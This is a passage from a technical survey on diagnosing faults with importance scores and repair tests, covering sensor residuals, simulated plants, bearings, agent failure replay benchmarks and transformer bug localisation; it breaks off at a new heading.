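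A fault of size $f$ in sensor 1 leaves a residual of $0.36f$ at sensor 1 and $0.48f$ at sensor 2. After squaring, sensor 1 has 36% of the total contribution and sensor 2, which is healthy, has 64%. These shares are the same for any fault size, because both contributions grow in proportion to $f^2$. A fault in sensor 2 produces the same split, so sensor 2 ranks first whichever sensor is broken.

The example leaves the readings in their original units. Engineers usually scale all sensors to the same variance. With only two sensors, this would divide the importance equally between them, but with three or more, healthy sensors can still rank first.

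The plot describes the alarm accurately, since the contributions add up to the SPE and each is exactly the amount that the formula attributes to that sensor. But an engineer who replaced sensor 2 because of the plot would have replaced the wrong sensor.

### Correcting one sensor at a time

Alcala and Qin (2009), in *Reconstruction-based contribution for process monitoring*, proposed a score that measures how far the SPE would fall if an engineer could correct one sensor's reading in the best possible way. For sensor $j$ it is

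$$\text{RBC}_j = \frac{(Cx)_j^2}{C_{jj}}$$

If only sensor $i$ has a fault, of size $f$, that sensor scores $C_{ii}f^2$ and any other sensor $j$ scores $C_{ji}^2f^2/C_{jj}$. Because $C$ is a projection matrix, $C_{ii}C_{jj}$ is never smaller than $C_{ji}^2$, so no healthy sensor can score higher than the faulty one, which contribution plots do not guarantee.

| Fault of size $f$ in sensor 1 | Sensor 1 (faulty) | Sensor 2 (healthy) |
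|---|---|---|
| Residual | $0.36f$ | $0.48f$ |
| Ordinary contribution | $0.1296f^2$ | $0.2304f^2$ |
| Reconstruction-based contribution | $0.36f^2$ | $0.36f^2$ |

The guarantee allows ties, and the two sensors tie here because correcting either reading to fit the other removes the whole residual. Their disagreement alone isn't enough to identify the faulty one. A third sensor that normally varies with both would break the tie, because it would still agree with the healthy one.

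The guarantee is also exact only when the other readings are at their averages, although it holds approximately for large faults. In a 2008 conference version of their paper, Alcala and Qin tested smaller faults by simulating 2,000 faults of random size in a process with six sensors. Among the faults that the SPE detected, contribution plots ranked the faulty sensor first in 78.3% of cases, and reconstruction-based contributions in 90.9%. With an alarm statistic that combines the SPE with a measure of variation inside the normal pattern, the figures rose to 97.0% and 99.0% of the faults that this statistic detected.

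Healthy sensors can also score highly. In a simulation with 15 variables, *Structured Sparsity Modeling for Improved Multivariate Statistical Analysis based Fault Isolation* (2020) found that the method ranked the faulty variable first but also gave high scores to four others. *PCA Methods and Evidence Based Filtering for Robust Aircraft Sensor Fault Diagnosis* (Cartocci, Costante and colleagues, 2022) used a filter to suppress momentary diagnostic errors on a light aircraft. Every tenth of a second, the filter adds 0.01 to the total of the top-scored sensor and subtracts 0.005 from the others. It reports a fault when a total reaches 0.2, which takes at least two seconds. However, if a healthy sensor always ranks first, the filter will accumulate evidence against it.

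The same tie occurs with newer methods for neural networks. *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (Mishra, Patil and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that replaces one sensor's readings with readings from normal periods in which the other sensors behaved similarly, then measures how far the anomaly score falls. The method found known root-cause sensors more accurately than existing methods on two benchmarks, one from a water treatment plant with 51 sensors. In the two-sensor example, however, it would replace either sensor's reading with one that fits the other's, and both sensors would again score $0.36f^2$.

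A broken sensor is an unusually easy case for importance scores, because the faulty measurement is the root cause. But a clogged nozzle changes the temperature and vibration readings while both sensors work correctly. Alcala and Qin's method can also score a pattern of changed readings, such as high temperature with high vibration, but an engineer has to know which pattern each fault produces.

### Correctness and consistency

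In *ABIGX*, Zhuo, Qian and colleagues (2023) separately measured the scores' correctness, meaning whether they find the true faulty variables, and their consistency, meaning whether they match the model's behaviour. Testing consistency requires only the model, as in the removal tests on machine sounds, but testing correctness requires knowing where the fault is.

The study measured correctness with the AUC, here the probability that a truly faulty variable scores higher than another variable chosen at random, and with the sum of the truly faulty variables' scores. To measure consistency, it copied values from the faulty reading into a normal one, starting with the highest-scored variable. The faster the model's output rises towards "fault", the better the scores match the model. A second version of the test does the reverse, replacing faulty values with normal ones.

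Zhuo and colleagues' method, ABIGX, first searches for a small change to the faulty reading that makes the model treat it as normal. It then adds up the model's gradients along the path between the changed reading and the original. Integrated gradients does the same, but starts from a normal sample instead of the changed reading. For PCA detectors, Zhuo and colleagues proved that contribution plots and reconstruction-based contributions are special cases of ABIGX.

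The tests used the Tennessee Eastman Process, a simulated chemical plant that researchers have used as a benchmark since 1993. The diagnosing models were an autoencoder, which detects faults by reconstructing its input, and a neural network that classifies them. The table gives the AUC for correctness and the copying test result for consistency, and higher is better for both.

| Method | Detector: correctness | Detector: consistency | Classifier: correctness | Classifier: consistency |
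|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABIGX | 0.382 | 0.922 | 0.557 | 0.890 |
| ABIGX, one variable at a time | 0.478 | 0.903 | 0.584 | 0.723 |
| Plain gradients | 0.470 | 0.897 | 0.573 | 0.732 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.395 | 0.913 | 0.415 | 0.886 |

On the detector, every method had high consistency and a correctness below 0.5, so a random ranking would have been better at finding the true variables. Consistency would also have been a poor basis for choosing a correct method. Integrated gradients matched the classifier much better than plain gradients did but was worse at finding the fault.

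ABIGX did better on images of silicon wafers, where the defect is visible as a pattern of bad chips. Its correctness was 0.839 and its consistency was 0.859.

Zhuo and colleagues attribute some of the errors on classifiers to what they call fault-class smearing. A classifier has to separate each fault from normal operation and from the other faults, so it also uses variables that are normal in the case being diagnosed. In their toy example, each of $N$ fault types shifts a different variable by $f$. For each fault, the best linear classifier gives that fault's variable a weight of $N/(2N-1)$ and each other fault's variable a weight of $-1/(2N-1)$.

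With four fault types, the weights are $4/7$ for the shifted variable and $-1/7$ for each of the other three. Plain gradients score variables by the size of these weights, so the healthy variables together receive three-quarters as much importance as the faulty one. These scores correctly describe the classifier, because a normal reading on variable 2 is a reason to rule out fault 2, but they distract a mechanic from the faulty variable. Integrated gradients also accounts for how far each variable has moved from normal. If the fault shifts its variable by ten times the normal spread, the healthy variables' combined importance falls from 75% to about 6% of the faulty one's. Zhuo and colleagues argue that ABIGX reduces it further by avoiding readings that resemble other faults.

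### A cause that no sensor measures

The correctness figures depend on which variables are counted as true root causes. Fault 14 in the Tennessee Eastman Process is a sticking valve in the reactor's cooling water supply. Zhuo and colleagues list three variables as its root causes: the valve setting, the temperature of the water leaving the cooling system and the temperature of the reactor. Both temperatures are effects of the valve's behaviour, so a method could receive the highest score for ranking two symptoms first.

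*Explainability for Fault Detection System in Chemical Processes* (Gravanis, Kyriakou and colleagues, 2026) reports the same three variables as the explanation of a different fault, Fault 11, in which the cooling water arrives at varying temperatures. A neural network recognised this fault with 99% accuracy, and both SHAP and integrated gradients gave the highest scores to the reactor temperature, the valve setting and the temperature of the outgoing water. The temperature of the incoming water is not among the plant's 53 recorded variables, so, as with the clogged nozzle, no ranking of the measurements could have put the cause first.

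The valve setting also scores highly when nothing is wrong with the valve. The plant's control system adjusts the valve to keep the reactor at the right temperature, so the setting changes in response to warm water. An engineer who replaced the valve because of its score would fix Fault 14 but not Fault 11.

Gravanis and colleagues present their results as a way to help find the affected part of the plant, and the scores do that well. For Fault 11, both methods point to the reactor's cooling system. When the plant loses its supply of one raw material, they point to the valve that controls that supply.

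The two methods gave different results for Fault 8, which varies the composition of an incoming stream. SHAP gave the most importance to the compressor's power use and the temperature of cooling water leaving the separator, while integrated gradients gave the most to two variables in the reactor's cooling system. Gravanis and colleagues consider SHAP more informative because the variables it highlighted moved further from normal. This is a reasonable way to find strong symptoms, but a control system can cause the largest movements to occur far from the fault. Neither pair includes the stream's composition, which the plant does not measure.

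### Faults in a simulated spacecraft

In *Evaluating the Reliability of Explainable Machine Learning for Spacecraft Actuator Fault Detection*, Narayan and Martin had a more precise record of each fault's true source. They simulated a spacecraft with six thrusters and three reaction wheels, which turn the spacecraft by changing their spin. Each fault weakened the thrusters or the wheel on one axis for part of the flight. The commands sent to that axis and the resulting force or torque should score highly, since the fault appears as a gap between them.

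In each experiment, a random forest was trained on 15 flights and tested on another flight, and its correct alarms were explained with SHAP and LIME. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of a case, runs the classifier on them and fits a linear model to the outputs. The linear model's weights are the importance scores.

| Task | LIME ranked a correct measurement first | SHAP ranked a correct measurement first |
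|---|---|---|
| Turning in place | 45% | 41% |
| Approaching another spacecraft, same starting conditions | 36% | 49% |
| Approaching another spacecraft, random starting conditions | 27% | 32% |

SHAP and LIME often gave an engineer a useful shortlist of measurements. When every approach began under the same conditions, SHAP put a correct measurement in the top three in 82% of flights and LIME did so in 73%. With random starting conditions, SHAP did so in 64% and LIME in 60%. Scores were generally more accurate when the fault was severe and began early, and when there were few irrelevant measurements.

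These percentages should be compared with chance, but Narayan and Martin do not do this. The number of irrelevant measurements in the approach flights varied from 0 to 19. If there are two correct measurements, a random ranking puts one of them first 40% of the time with three irrelevant measurements, but less than 10% of the time with 19. The success rates therefore depend heavily on how many flights had few measurements to choose from.

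The random forest's F1 score, which combines the share of faults it caught with the share of its alarms that were right, was between 0.23 and 0.48 with random starting conditions. SHAP's agreement with the truth rose and fell with this score more closely than LIME's did, and Narayan and Martin infer from this that SHAP is more faithful to the model. This is plausible because a faithful explanation of a poor classifier should often point to the wrong measurements, but they did not test it by changing the model's inputs and observing its output.

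Two features of the design made the task easier than a real diagnosis. The explanations covered only correct alarms, so the results don't show what an engineer would see after a false one. In each experiment, the training faults and the test fault affected the same type of actuator on the same axis, so the forest had to detect that fault but not distinguish a weak thruster on one axis from one on another.

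### Frequencies known from physics

For bearings, mechanics provides a standard that doesn't depend on a simulation. When the outer ring has a crack, each passing ball strikes it, and engineers can calculate the frequency of these impacts from the bearing's dimensions and speed. They look for this frequency in the envelope spectrum, which shows how often the strength of the vibration rises and falls. *A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis* (2026) points out that there is no such theoretical value for an importance map, so experts usually judge the map's plausibility by eye.

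Decker, Lebacher and Tresp (2023), in *Does Your Model Think Like an Engineer?*, compared importance scores with the calculated crack frequency. Their neural networks took raw vibration signals as input, and scores for individual moments in a signal are almost impossible to interpret. They therefore put a step in front of each trained network that converted an envelope spectrum back into the original signal. The network's decisions stayed the same, but the scores now applied to frequencies. They then calculated the share of importance that fell within 2% of the crack frequency or its first ten multiples.

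The networks learned from healthy and deliberately damaged bearings, all running at 1,500 revolutions per minute. The first test used bearings with real faults from accelerated wear, and the second used real faults at 900 revolutions per minute. The table gives the share of faults each model detected.

| Model | Artificial faults (training data) | Real faults | Real faults at a new speed |
|---|---|---|---|
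| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 95.6% | 58.1% |
| LSTM (a network for sequences) | 99.3% | 81.4% | 52.4% |
| Fully connected network | 99.6% | 63.9% | 46.2% |
| Threshold on the envelope spectrum | 81.5% | 75.1% | 84.4% |

All three networks performed very well on the training data, but their importance scores differed. For faults visible in the envelope spectrum, the crack frequencies had the most importance in the convolutional network, followed by the LSTM and then the fully connected network. The networks' performance on real faults followed the same order. This is encouraging evidence that agreement with physics can predict which model will perform well under new conditions, but three models can be ranked in only six ways, so the two orders would match by chance one time in six.

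The simple threshold found more faults at the new speed than any network did, but it had an advantage because Decker and colleagues chose the best threshold value separately for each dataset.

A high share at the crack frequency shows that a network uses a sign with a known physical link to the damage. A low share is harder to interpret. On faults that the threshold missed, the networks relied mostly on other frequencies, which could reflect quirks of the recordings or real signs of damage that engineers do not normally use.

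### Other faults and other models

When a fault's true source is known, a test can show that an importance score pointed to the right variable, but only for the faults and model tested. In the bearing study, the fully connected network found nearly all the artificial faults but missed more than a third of the real ones. Deliberate damage tends to be cleaner than damage from wear. The spacecraft faults were simpler still, with one axis weakened by a constant amount, whereas real actuators can fail gradually, intermittently or several at once.

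In *Detect, Explain, Interpret*, Stanzione, Barbe and colleagues (2026) injected faults into a real cluster of servers running Scality's storage software. They disconnected disks, cut servers off from the network and killed storage processes while recording 171 measurements every minute. Experts labelled the measurements that belonged to the targeted components. Three of the best fault detectors ranked the labelled measurements hardly better than chance.

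The results were worst for disk failures, where a failed disk affected only four of the labelled measurements on average. They were best when several storage processes failed at once, but about 140 of the 171 measurements were correct answers in that case, so a random choice would be right 82% of the time. The system is designed to keep working through a failure, so when a storage process stops, others take over its work. The resulting changes in the healthy components may have drawn importance away from the failed one, much as smearing does between sensors.

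A good result for SHAP on one model doesn't guarantee a good result on another. Li and Groth (2026) note in *Toward Trustworthy Diagnostic Reasoning for AI-Based Fault Diagnosis in Safety-Critical Systems* that one model may follow the physical spread of a fault while another relies on a quirk of the data. Retraining a model could replace the first kind of reasoning with the second without lowering its benchmark accuracy, so engineers would have to repeat the check on known faults after each update.

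Ideally, those checks would use real faults that someone had traced to their source by inspection. Such faults are scarce. Decker and colleagues had thousands of recordings of real damage, but from only five bearings.

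## Testing a suspected cause by repairing it

To test whether a component is causing a fault, engineers can repair only that component, rerun the system under otherwise equal conditions, and check whether the failure disappears. If a mechanic clears the nozzle of an overheating cutting machine and the head stays cool on the next job, that is much better evidence of a clogged nozzle than any importance score.

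One successful rerun can still be misleading, because the next job may have been easier or the machine may have cooled overnight. The repaired and unrepaired machines should therefore do the same job under the same conditions. For a training program, those conditions include the random seed, a number that fixes random choices such as the order of the training data. If the seeds differ, a lucky data order could look like a successful repair.

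The engineer should also repair an unrelated component, stopping and restarting the system in the same way. If the failure disappears then too, the restart may have fixed it. The engineer should run both tests several times, since an intermittent fault can disappear by chance in a single run.

### Repairs inside a simulation

A repair test is easiest when the engineer has a complete list of possible causes and can repair each one exactly. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) created such a case in *A Structural Dynamics Graph World Model*, using a simulation built as a graph. Each node has a rule for how its state changes, and each edge has a rule for how one node affects another. The researchers injected six kinds of fault: a wrong node parameter, a missing edge, a wrong gate (which controls whether an effect passes along an edge), a wrong delay, a wrongly mapped sensor and a process missing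 from the model.

They compared three ways of ranking the candidate sources. The first was random. The second used the size of the residual, which is how far the simulation was from the correct values at each place. The third, counterfactual repair, repaired each candidate in turn, reran the simulation and ranked the candidates by how much the error fell.

| Method | True source ranked first | True source in top three | False-positive rate |
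|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.100 | 0.567 | 1.000 |
| Residual size | 0.333 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Counterfactual repair | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |

Ranking candidates by residual size always gave a useful shortlist but usually put the wrong candidate first. This is probably because errors spread along the edges, much as a fault in one sensor smears across others. A ranking also puts some candidate first when nothing is wrong, whereas a repair test can show that no repair helps.

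The random baseline is less reliable than it looks. On average, a random ranking should put the true source in the top three places three times as often as in first place, but here the ratio was almost six. Each method's first-place rate was also identical for all five seeds, so the repetitions added little information.

The perfect score for repair depends on the correct repair being available to try. Wang and colleagues ensured this by specifying the nodes, edges and kinds of fault in advance. They explain that the correct repair always reduced the error most, however severe the fault. They acknowledge that the test does not cover unforeseen faults, and they do not claim to have identified causes in real systems.

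They also used their method to model real rivers. A repair in such a model predicts what would happen in the river only if the model's edges match real causal influences and someone could make the same change in practice. The river data could not be used to check these predictions, because nobody observed how the water would have flowed after a different action.

### Replaying an agent's mistake

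Real repair tests are easier in software because a developer can restore an earlier state and try again. This is useful for language-model agents, which carry out long tasks by calling tools. Researchers often explain an agent's failure by having a person or another model read the transcript and name the mistake. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that reading the transcript this way cannot separate a cause from something that merely accompanied the failure. They propose restoring the state before the suspected step, changing only the supposed mistake, and letting the same agent continue.

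Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, turned this test into a benchmark. Small models acted as workers in the simulated back office of an online retailer, where they issued refunds, handled recalls and recorded damaged stock. For each of 62 failed runs, a second model, the diagnoser, read the transcript, chose one step and proposed one replacement action. The benchmark program restored the state before that step, carried out the replacement and let the worker continue five times. As a control, it also repeated the worker's original action at the same step and let the worker continue five times. The score, causal repair, is the difference in success rates:

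$$\text{causal repair} = 100 \times \frac{s_{\text{new}} - s_{\text{old}}}{5}$$

Here $s_{\text{new}}$ is the number of successes among the five continuations after the replacement, and $s_{\text{old}}$ is the number after the original action. The result is in percentage points. Canale and Soulis also removed free-text explanations from the replacement action so that a diagnoser could not use them to send the worker instructions.

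The control was necessary because 27.7% of the continuations succeeded without any repair when the program repeated the original action at a randomly chosen step. The best of the 13 diagnosers, Grok 4.7, had a success rate of 55.8% and a causal repair of 51.3 percentage points. None of the 78 differences between pairs of diagnosers was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the ranking is little evidence of which diagnosers are better. There were five failures that no diagnoser repaired.

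In one run, the worker had to compensate a customer for late deliveries. It issued the correct refunds, but its email to the customer was missing or incomplete. The table shows what happened when diagnosers changed different steps.

| Step | Replacement action | Successes after replacement | Successes after original action | Causal repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | Look up one order | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
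| 34 | Look up a different order | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 |
| 42 | Refund €12.26 instead of €2.66 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |
| 43 | Send a new email | 4 or 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +60 or +80 |

Looking up an order at step 34 and repeating the original refund at step 42 each led to three successes. Only the order lookup was a repair, but without the control the two would look equally good. Changing the refund made the results worse because the original amount was right.

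Five continuations give only weak evidence about a single repair. If looking up the order made no difference, all three successes would still occur in the repaired continuations about one time in 12. The averages over 62 failures are more reliable.

Replacing a step can also repair a failure when the worker went wrong at a different step. Looking up an order nine steps before the faulty email helped, for example. Across the benchmark, actions that made the worker read something it had skipped scored 41.1 points on causal repair, close to the 46.5 points for redoing the faulty action. Canale and Soulis accept that their score measures whether an intervention works and may not identify the earliest cause.

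Causal repair is still harder to game than agreement with labels. In earlier work, always blaming the last step matched the labels 67% to 96% of the time on existing benchmarks. But forcing GPT-6.1 Sol to choose the last step lowered its causal repair score from 45.2 to 28.1 points.

### Restoring the same run

A replay is a fair test only if the restored run matches the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp checked for this match using 24 saved states of an environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. They replaced the language model with a fixed script, so any difference had to come from the restoration.

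They restored identical copies of each state and gave them the same seed as the original run. The copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run's continuation in nine of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The seed fixes a sequence of random numbers, and the copies were at a different position in that sequence from the original run, which had already used some of the numbers. Once the researchers saved and restored that position, all the copies matched the original.

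Comparing two restored copies would have missed this error, so researchers need to check that an unrepaired copy reproduces the original run. Canale and Soulis did a similar check by re-executing every recorded action and checking that each observation was identical. Checking only the final outcome would not have been enough in Pakhomov and Nijkamp's experiment, because the outcome never changed, even when the steps did. They did not test whether such differences would alter a language model's behaviour.

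Editing an agent's history also doesn't undo what the agent did. If an agent refunded the wrong amount and a researcher edits the transcript to show the right one, the database still holds the wrong amount and now contradicts the transcript. To measure the full effect of the mistake, the researcher has to correct both the transcript and the database, or restart from a point before the refund.

Some methods skip part of the rerun. *CausalFlow* (2026) searches for a minimal edit to one step that turns failure into success, in tasks such as mathematics, coding and medical browsing. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, it re-executes the later steps where it can and predicts them otherwise. A predicted success is weaker evidence than one obtained by re-execution, because the prediction may repeat the misunderstanding behind the diagnosis.

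### Diagnosis from a description of the system

A repair test needs a suspected cause, which engineers can find by model-based diagnosis, starting from a description of the working system. Ray Reiter set out one version, consistency-based diagnosis, in 1987. *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (Bertossi, 2026) explains this version with a small logic circuit and connects it to a formal theory of causes.

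The circuit has two gates. Gate A is an AND gate, which outputs 1 only if inputs $a$ and $b$ are both 1. Its output, $x$, goes into gate O, an OR gate, along with a third input, $c$. Gate O outputs 1 if either $x$ or $c$ is 1, and its output is $d$. The description covers only gates that work properly:

$$\neg ab_A \rightarrow (x \leftrightarrow a \land b), \qquad \neg ab_O \rightarrow (d \leftrightarrow x \lor c)$$

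Here $ab_A$ and $ab_O$ mean that gates A and O, respectively, are abnormal. A set of gates is a diagnosis if the description is consistent with the observations when we assume that those gates are abnormal and the rest are normal.

In Bertossi's example, $a = 1$, $b = 0$, $c = 1$ and $d = 0$. A working OR gate would output 1 because $c$ is 1, so gate O must be faulty. The observations don't rule out a fault in gate A as well. Both {O} and {A, O} are therefore diagnoses, but only {O} is minimal, meaning that no proper subset of it is a diagnosis.

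Different inputs make the result less certain. If $a = 1$, $b = 1$, $c = 0$ and $d = 0$, either gate alone could be responsible.

| Gates assumed faulty | Fits $a=1, b=0, c=1, d=0$? | Fits $a=1, b=1, c=0, d=0$? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| A only | No | Yes |
| O only | Yes | Yes |
| A and O | Yes | Yes |

In the second case, {A} and {O} are both minimal, and the same observations cannot distinguish between them. An engineer could measure $x$. If it is 0, gate A is faulty, and if it is 1, gate O is. Replacing gate A with a working gate and repeating the inputs would also identify the faulty gate.

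Bertossi shows that these diagnoses correspond to actual causes, a term from Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's theory of what caused a particular event. A gate is an actual cause if it belongs to a minimal diagnosis. The other gates in that diagnosis form its contingency set, $\Gamma$, the further changes needed before changing this gate makes a difference. Its responsibility is

$$\text{Resp} = \frac{1}{1+|\Gamma|}$$

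using the smallest contingency set. In the first case, gate O has a responsibility of 1 and gate A of 0. In the second, both gates have a responsibility of 1, although perhaps only one is broken. Now suppose that two separate gates each have their own output and both outputs are wrong. Both gates are certainly faulty, yet each has a responsibility of only 1/2, because assuming one fault does not account for the other wrong output. Responsibility is therefore not the probability that a component is broken.

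The "interventions" in this calculation change assumptions in the description of the circuit, so they do not repair the circuit. Bertossi also applies the calculation to a classifier by treating the classifier's inputs, instead of gates, as possibly abnormal, which makes responsibility an importance score for those inputs. The same formula can score a machine's components or a model's inputs, depending on what the variables represent.

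A stricter approach, abduction, requires the assumed fault to imply the wrong output, not just be compatible with it. Bertossi showed in an earlier paper, using the same circuit, that this requires a description of how faulty gates behave. Without one, "gate O is abnormal" is compatible with an output of either 0 or 1.

### Estimating causes from existing runs

Testing every suspected cause can take too long, so developers also look for causes in runs they already have. In statistical fault localisation, they record which program statements each test executes and which tests fail, then give each statement a suspicion score. *Improving Fault Localization by Integrating Value and Predicate Based Causal Inference Techniques* (2021) points out that most of these methods measure correlation, so their scores can be distorted by confounders, which are factors that affect both the suspected cause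 and the outcome.

Suppose a program contains a faulty statement P and a harmless statement S, which can run only after P has run. A developer runs 100 tests.

| Statements executed | Tests | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither P nor S | 50 | 0 | 0% |
| P but not S | 25 | 10 | 40% |
| P and S | 25 | 10 | 40% |

P is a confounder because it causes the failures and also determines whether S can run. S looks suspicious because tests that execute it fail 40% of the time, while the other 75 fail 13% of the time. But among tests that execute P, the failure rate is the same whether or not S runs.

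Baah, Podgurski and Harrold (2010) used Pearl's back-door criterion to make this kind of adjustment. The criterion identifies which variables to hold fixed so that the remaining association reflects a causal effect, provided that the causal graph is right. For a program, they took the graph from the dependences between statements. This justified a linear model for estimating how executing a statement affects failure. For the example, such a model could be

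$$\text{failure rate} = \alpha + \tau S + \beta P$$

where $S$ and $P$ are 1 if the test executes the statement and 0 otherwise. The data give $\alpha = 0$, $\beta = 0.4$ and $\tau = 0$, so all of the blame goes to P. Baah and colleagues report that their model made fault localisation significantly more effective.

The adjustment needs suitable tests. In *Matching Test Cases for Effective Fault Localization*, Baah, Podgurski and Harrold describe two obstacles: tests that execute a statement may differ in other ways from tests that do not, or there may be no comparable tests. If every test that executed P also executed S, no calculation could separate their effects, and the developer would have to write a new test that runs P without S. Even a correct estimate measures only the effect of executing a statement, which can differ from the effect of repairing it. For example, skipping a faulty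 calculation may crash the program, while correcting it makes the program work.

In cloud services, engineers usually have to work out the causal graph as well. *Anomaly Detection and Root Cause Analysis for Microservice Systems* (2026) describes methods that build a graph from measurements of the services, then search it for the source of a failure. CIRCA builds its graph from domain knowledge and causal assumptions, then uses statistical tests to find the source. CausalRCA learns a weighted graph from the measurements and ranks possible sources with PageRank, an algorithm designed to rank web pages by their links. RUN also uses PageRank, but builds its graph by testing whether past values of one measurement help predict another.

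Inferring causes from prediction can give the wrong causal direction. If a slow database delays two services and one reacts sooner, that service's past values help to predict delays in the other. A method without measurements of the database could wrongly identify the service that reacted sooner as the cause. The 2026 study therefore evaluates both how well methods recover the causal graph and how well they locate the root cause, using six synthetic datasets and four datasets from three benchmark systems. Engineers can check the service that a method ranks first by repairing it in a copy of the system and restarting another service as a control.

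### When a repair gives the wrong impression

A repair can remove the symptoms and leave the fault in place. If a mechanic fits a stronger coolant pump, it may push enough coolant through a partly clogged nozzle to keep the head cool. This shows that more coolant prevents overheating, but not that the old pump was faulty. Inspecting the nozzle or running a more demanding job could reveal the clog.

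Several different repairs can also work equally well. For programs that train neural networks, *An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning* (2024) found an average of 69 alternative solutions for artificial faults and 28 for real ones. As Kim and colleagues explain, such a search changes a program in small ways, measures the trained model's performance, and keeps changes that leave performance about the same. It then repeats this from each version it kept, producing a network of programs that perform equally well.

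These alternatives make a successful repair weaker evidence about the original mistake. For instance, a developer might compensate for badly chosen initial weights by lowering the learning rate. Better accuracy would show that the lower rate helps, but the developer would need to know how the program was meant to work to decide which setting was the defect. *Causal Testing* (2018) similarly argues that, in ordinary software, finding the relevant line or reducing a failing input to its smallest form often does not explain why the code is wrong.

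If the failure continues after a repair, that doesn't rule out the suspected cause, because a second fault may be enough to cause the failure on its own. Testing two suspected causes properly takes four versions of the system: one with neither repair, two with one repair each, and one with both. Ten suspected causes would require 1,024 versions, so engineers usually have to choose which combinations to test.

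*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) resamples a step by having the agent choose again under the same policy, then measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts. It uses Shapley values to divide credit among steps that interact. If two steps receive equal credit, a developer still can't tell whether both must be corrected or only one, as with the missing softmax and the wrong loss function. The method was validated on synthetic cases with known answers.

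### Experiments for DEFault++

For each injected fault, Jahan and colleagues fine-tuned a faulty version of the transformer and a clean one with matched seeds. The clean version shows how the model behaves without the fault, which is why they consider their root-cause labels causally grounded. A repair test needs such a pair, but it also needs a record of which measurements each fault should change, and Jahan and colleagues do not have one.

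Independently validated annotations of the feature groups would provide a reference, but experts can be wrong about where a fault's effects appear. Jahan and colleagues also propose controlled faults with known effects on the measurements, which would rely less on expert judgement. For each seed, researchers could subtract the clean run's measurements from the faulty run's and look for differences larger than the usual variation between seeds.

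In such an experiment, a fault in the output layer cannot change the attention scores before the first weight update, because the data pass through attention first. After the update, gradients may have carried the fault's effects back through the whole network. Early measurements would therefore show most clearly what the fault affects directly, and later ones would show how its effects spread.

Researchers would also have to compare root causes with each other. DEFault++'s importance scores concern the choice between the predicted root cause and its nearest alternative. If two masking faults change the spread of attention equally, that measurement is a real effect of both but no help in telling them apart, so a low score for it would be correct. For a group $g$ and root causes $r$ and $r'$, the useful quantity is

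$$D_g(r,r') = \bigl[m_g(r)-m_g(\text{clean})\bigr] - \bigl[m_g(r')-m_g(\text{clean})\bigr]$$

where $m_g$ is the group's measurements. The clean values cancel, leaving the difference between the two faulty runs. An explanation should give high scores to groups where this difference is large and consistent across seeds. The separate comparisons with the clean run are still necessary to show what each fault does.

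The same data could test the graph that DEFault++ uses to pass information between feature groups. When Jahan and colleagues randomly rewired the graph's connections, the F1 score for identifying fault categories in encoder models fell from 0.850 to 0.770. The original connections help the diagnosing model, but the researchers do not take this as proof that faults spread along them. They propose using fault-injection measurements to estimate each connection's strength. To test a connection, researchers could restore the clean values at its starting point while leaving the fault in place, and see whether the effect at the other end disappears.

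Finally, Jahan and colleagues want to study runs with several faults, because every faulty run in their benchmark contains only one. The 45 root causes for decoder models form 990 pairs, before varying the severity, the affected layers or the seed. They could start with pairs in connected components, where one fault is most likely to hide or amplify the effects of the other.

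## Presenting scores to the people who must fix the fault

Developers usually see a diagnosis before anyone has tested it with a repair. Jahan and colleagues studied how DEFault++'s diagnoses affect which repair developers choose. They gave 21 people with experience of transformers four written scenarios, each based on a real bug from the trace-to-code check. Every scenario included a description of the problem, logs and metrics, and two also included DEFault++'s diagnosis, which gave the fault category, the root cause and the supporting feature group. Participants chose the correct repair in 35 of 42 cases with the diagnosis and 24 of 42 without it. Their average confidence was 4.00 on a five-point scale with the diagnosis, compared with 3.38 without it.

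| Scenario | Root cause shown | Actual root cause | Correct without diagnosis | Correct with diagnosis | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | Dynamic mask | Dynamic mask | 8 of 12 (66.7%) | 9 of 9 (100%) | 3.75 → 4.11 |
| Positional | Indexing | Relative position | 4 of 9 (44.4%) | 10 of 12 (83.3%) | 2.78 → 3.75 |
| KV cache | Cache invalidation | Update synchronisation | 7 of 12 (58.3%) | 8 of 9 (88.9%) | 3.50 → 4.11 |
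| Variant | Dynamic dispatch | Variant configuration | 5 of 9 (55.6%) | 8 of 12 (66.7%) | 3.33 → 4.08 |

Three of the four root causes shown were wrong. In those three scenarios, participants chose the correct repair 26 times out of 33 with the diagnosis, compared with 16 out of 30 without it. Jahan and colleagues suggest that the category and the feature group can guide a developer even when the root cause is wrong. This is plausible, but participants saw all three together, so the category alone may account for the improvement. The paper also doesn't list the incorrect repairs that participants could choose, and if none of them matched the wrong root causes, participants couldn't have acted on those root causes.

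The variant scenario is the least encouraging because confidence rose by 0.75, while accuracy rose by only about one correct answer among 12 people, which could easily be chance. Confidence rose least in the masking scenario, the only one with a correct root cause, but it also started highest there.

Different people repaired each scenario with and without the diagnosis, because 12 participants completed one version of the survey and nine completed the other. The group of 12 made 15 correct repairs without the diagnosis and 18 with it, while the group of nine made nine without it and 17 with it. Eight of the 11 additional correct repairs therefore came from the smaller group, which had the diagnosis for the masking and cache scenarios. Jahan and colleagues treat the overall difference as an estimate and did not test its statistical significance.

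Judging by this study, a diagnosis with the right category probably helps people choose a repair from a written description. The study cannot show what happens when the category is wrong or the alarm is false, because no scenario included either. Jahan and colleagues propose a larger study of live debugging with different kinds of diagnostic error. Such a study could isolate the effect of the scores by showing some participants only the category and root cause, others the feature groups as well, and the rest feature groups from a different run.

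### Following wrong advice

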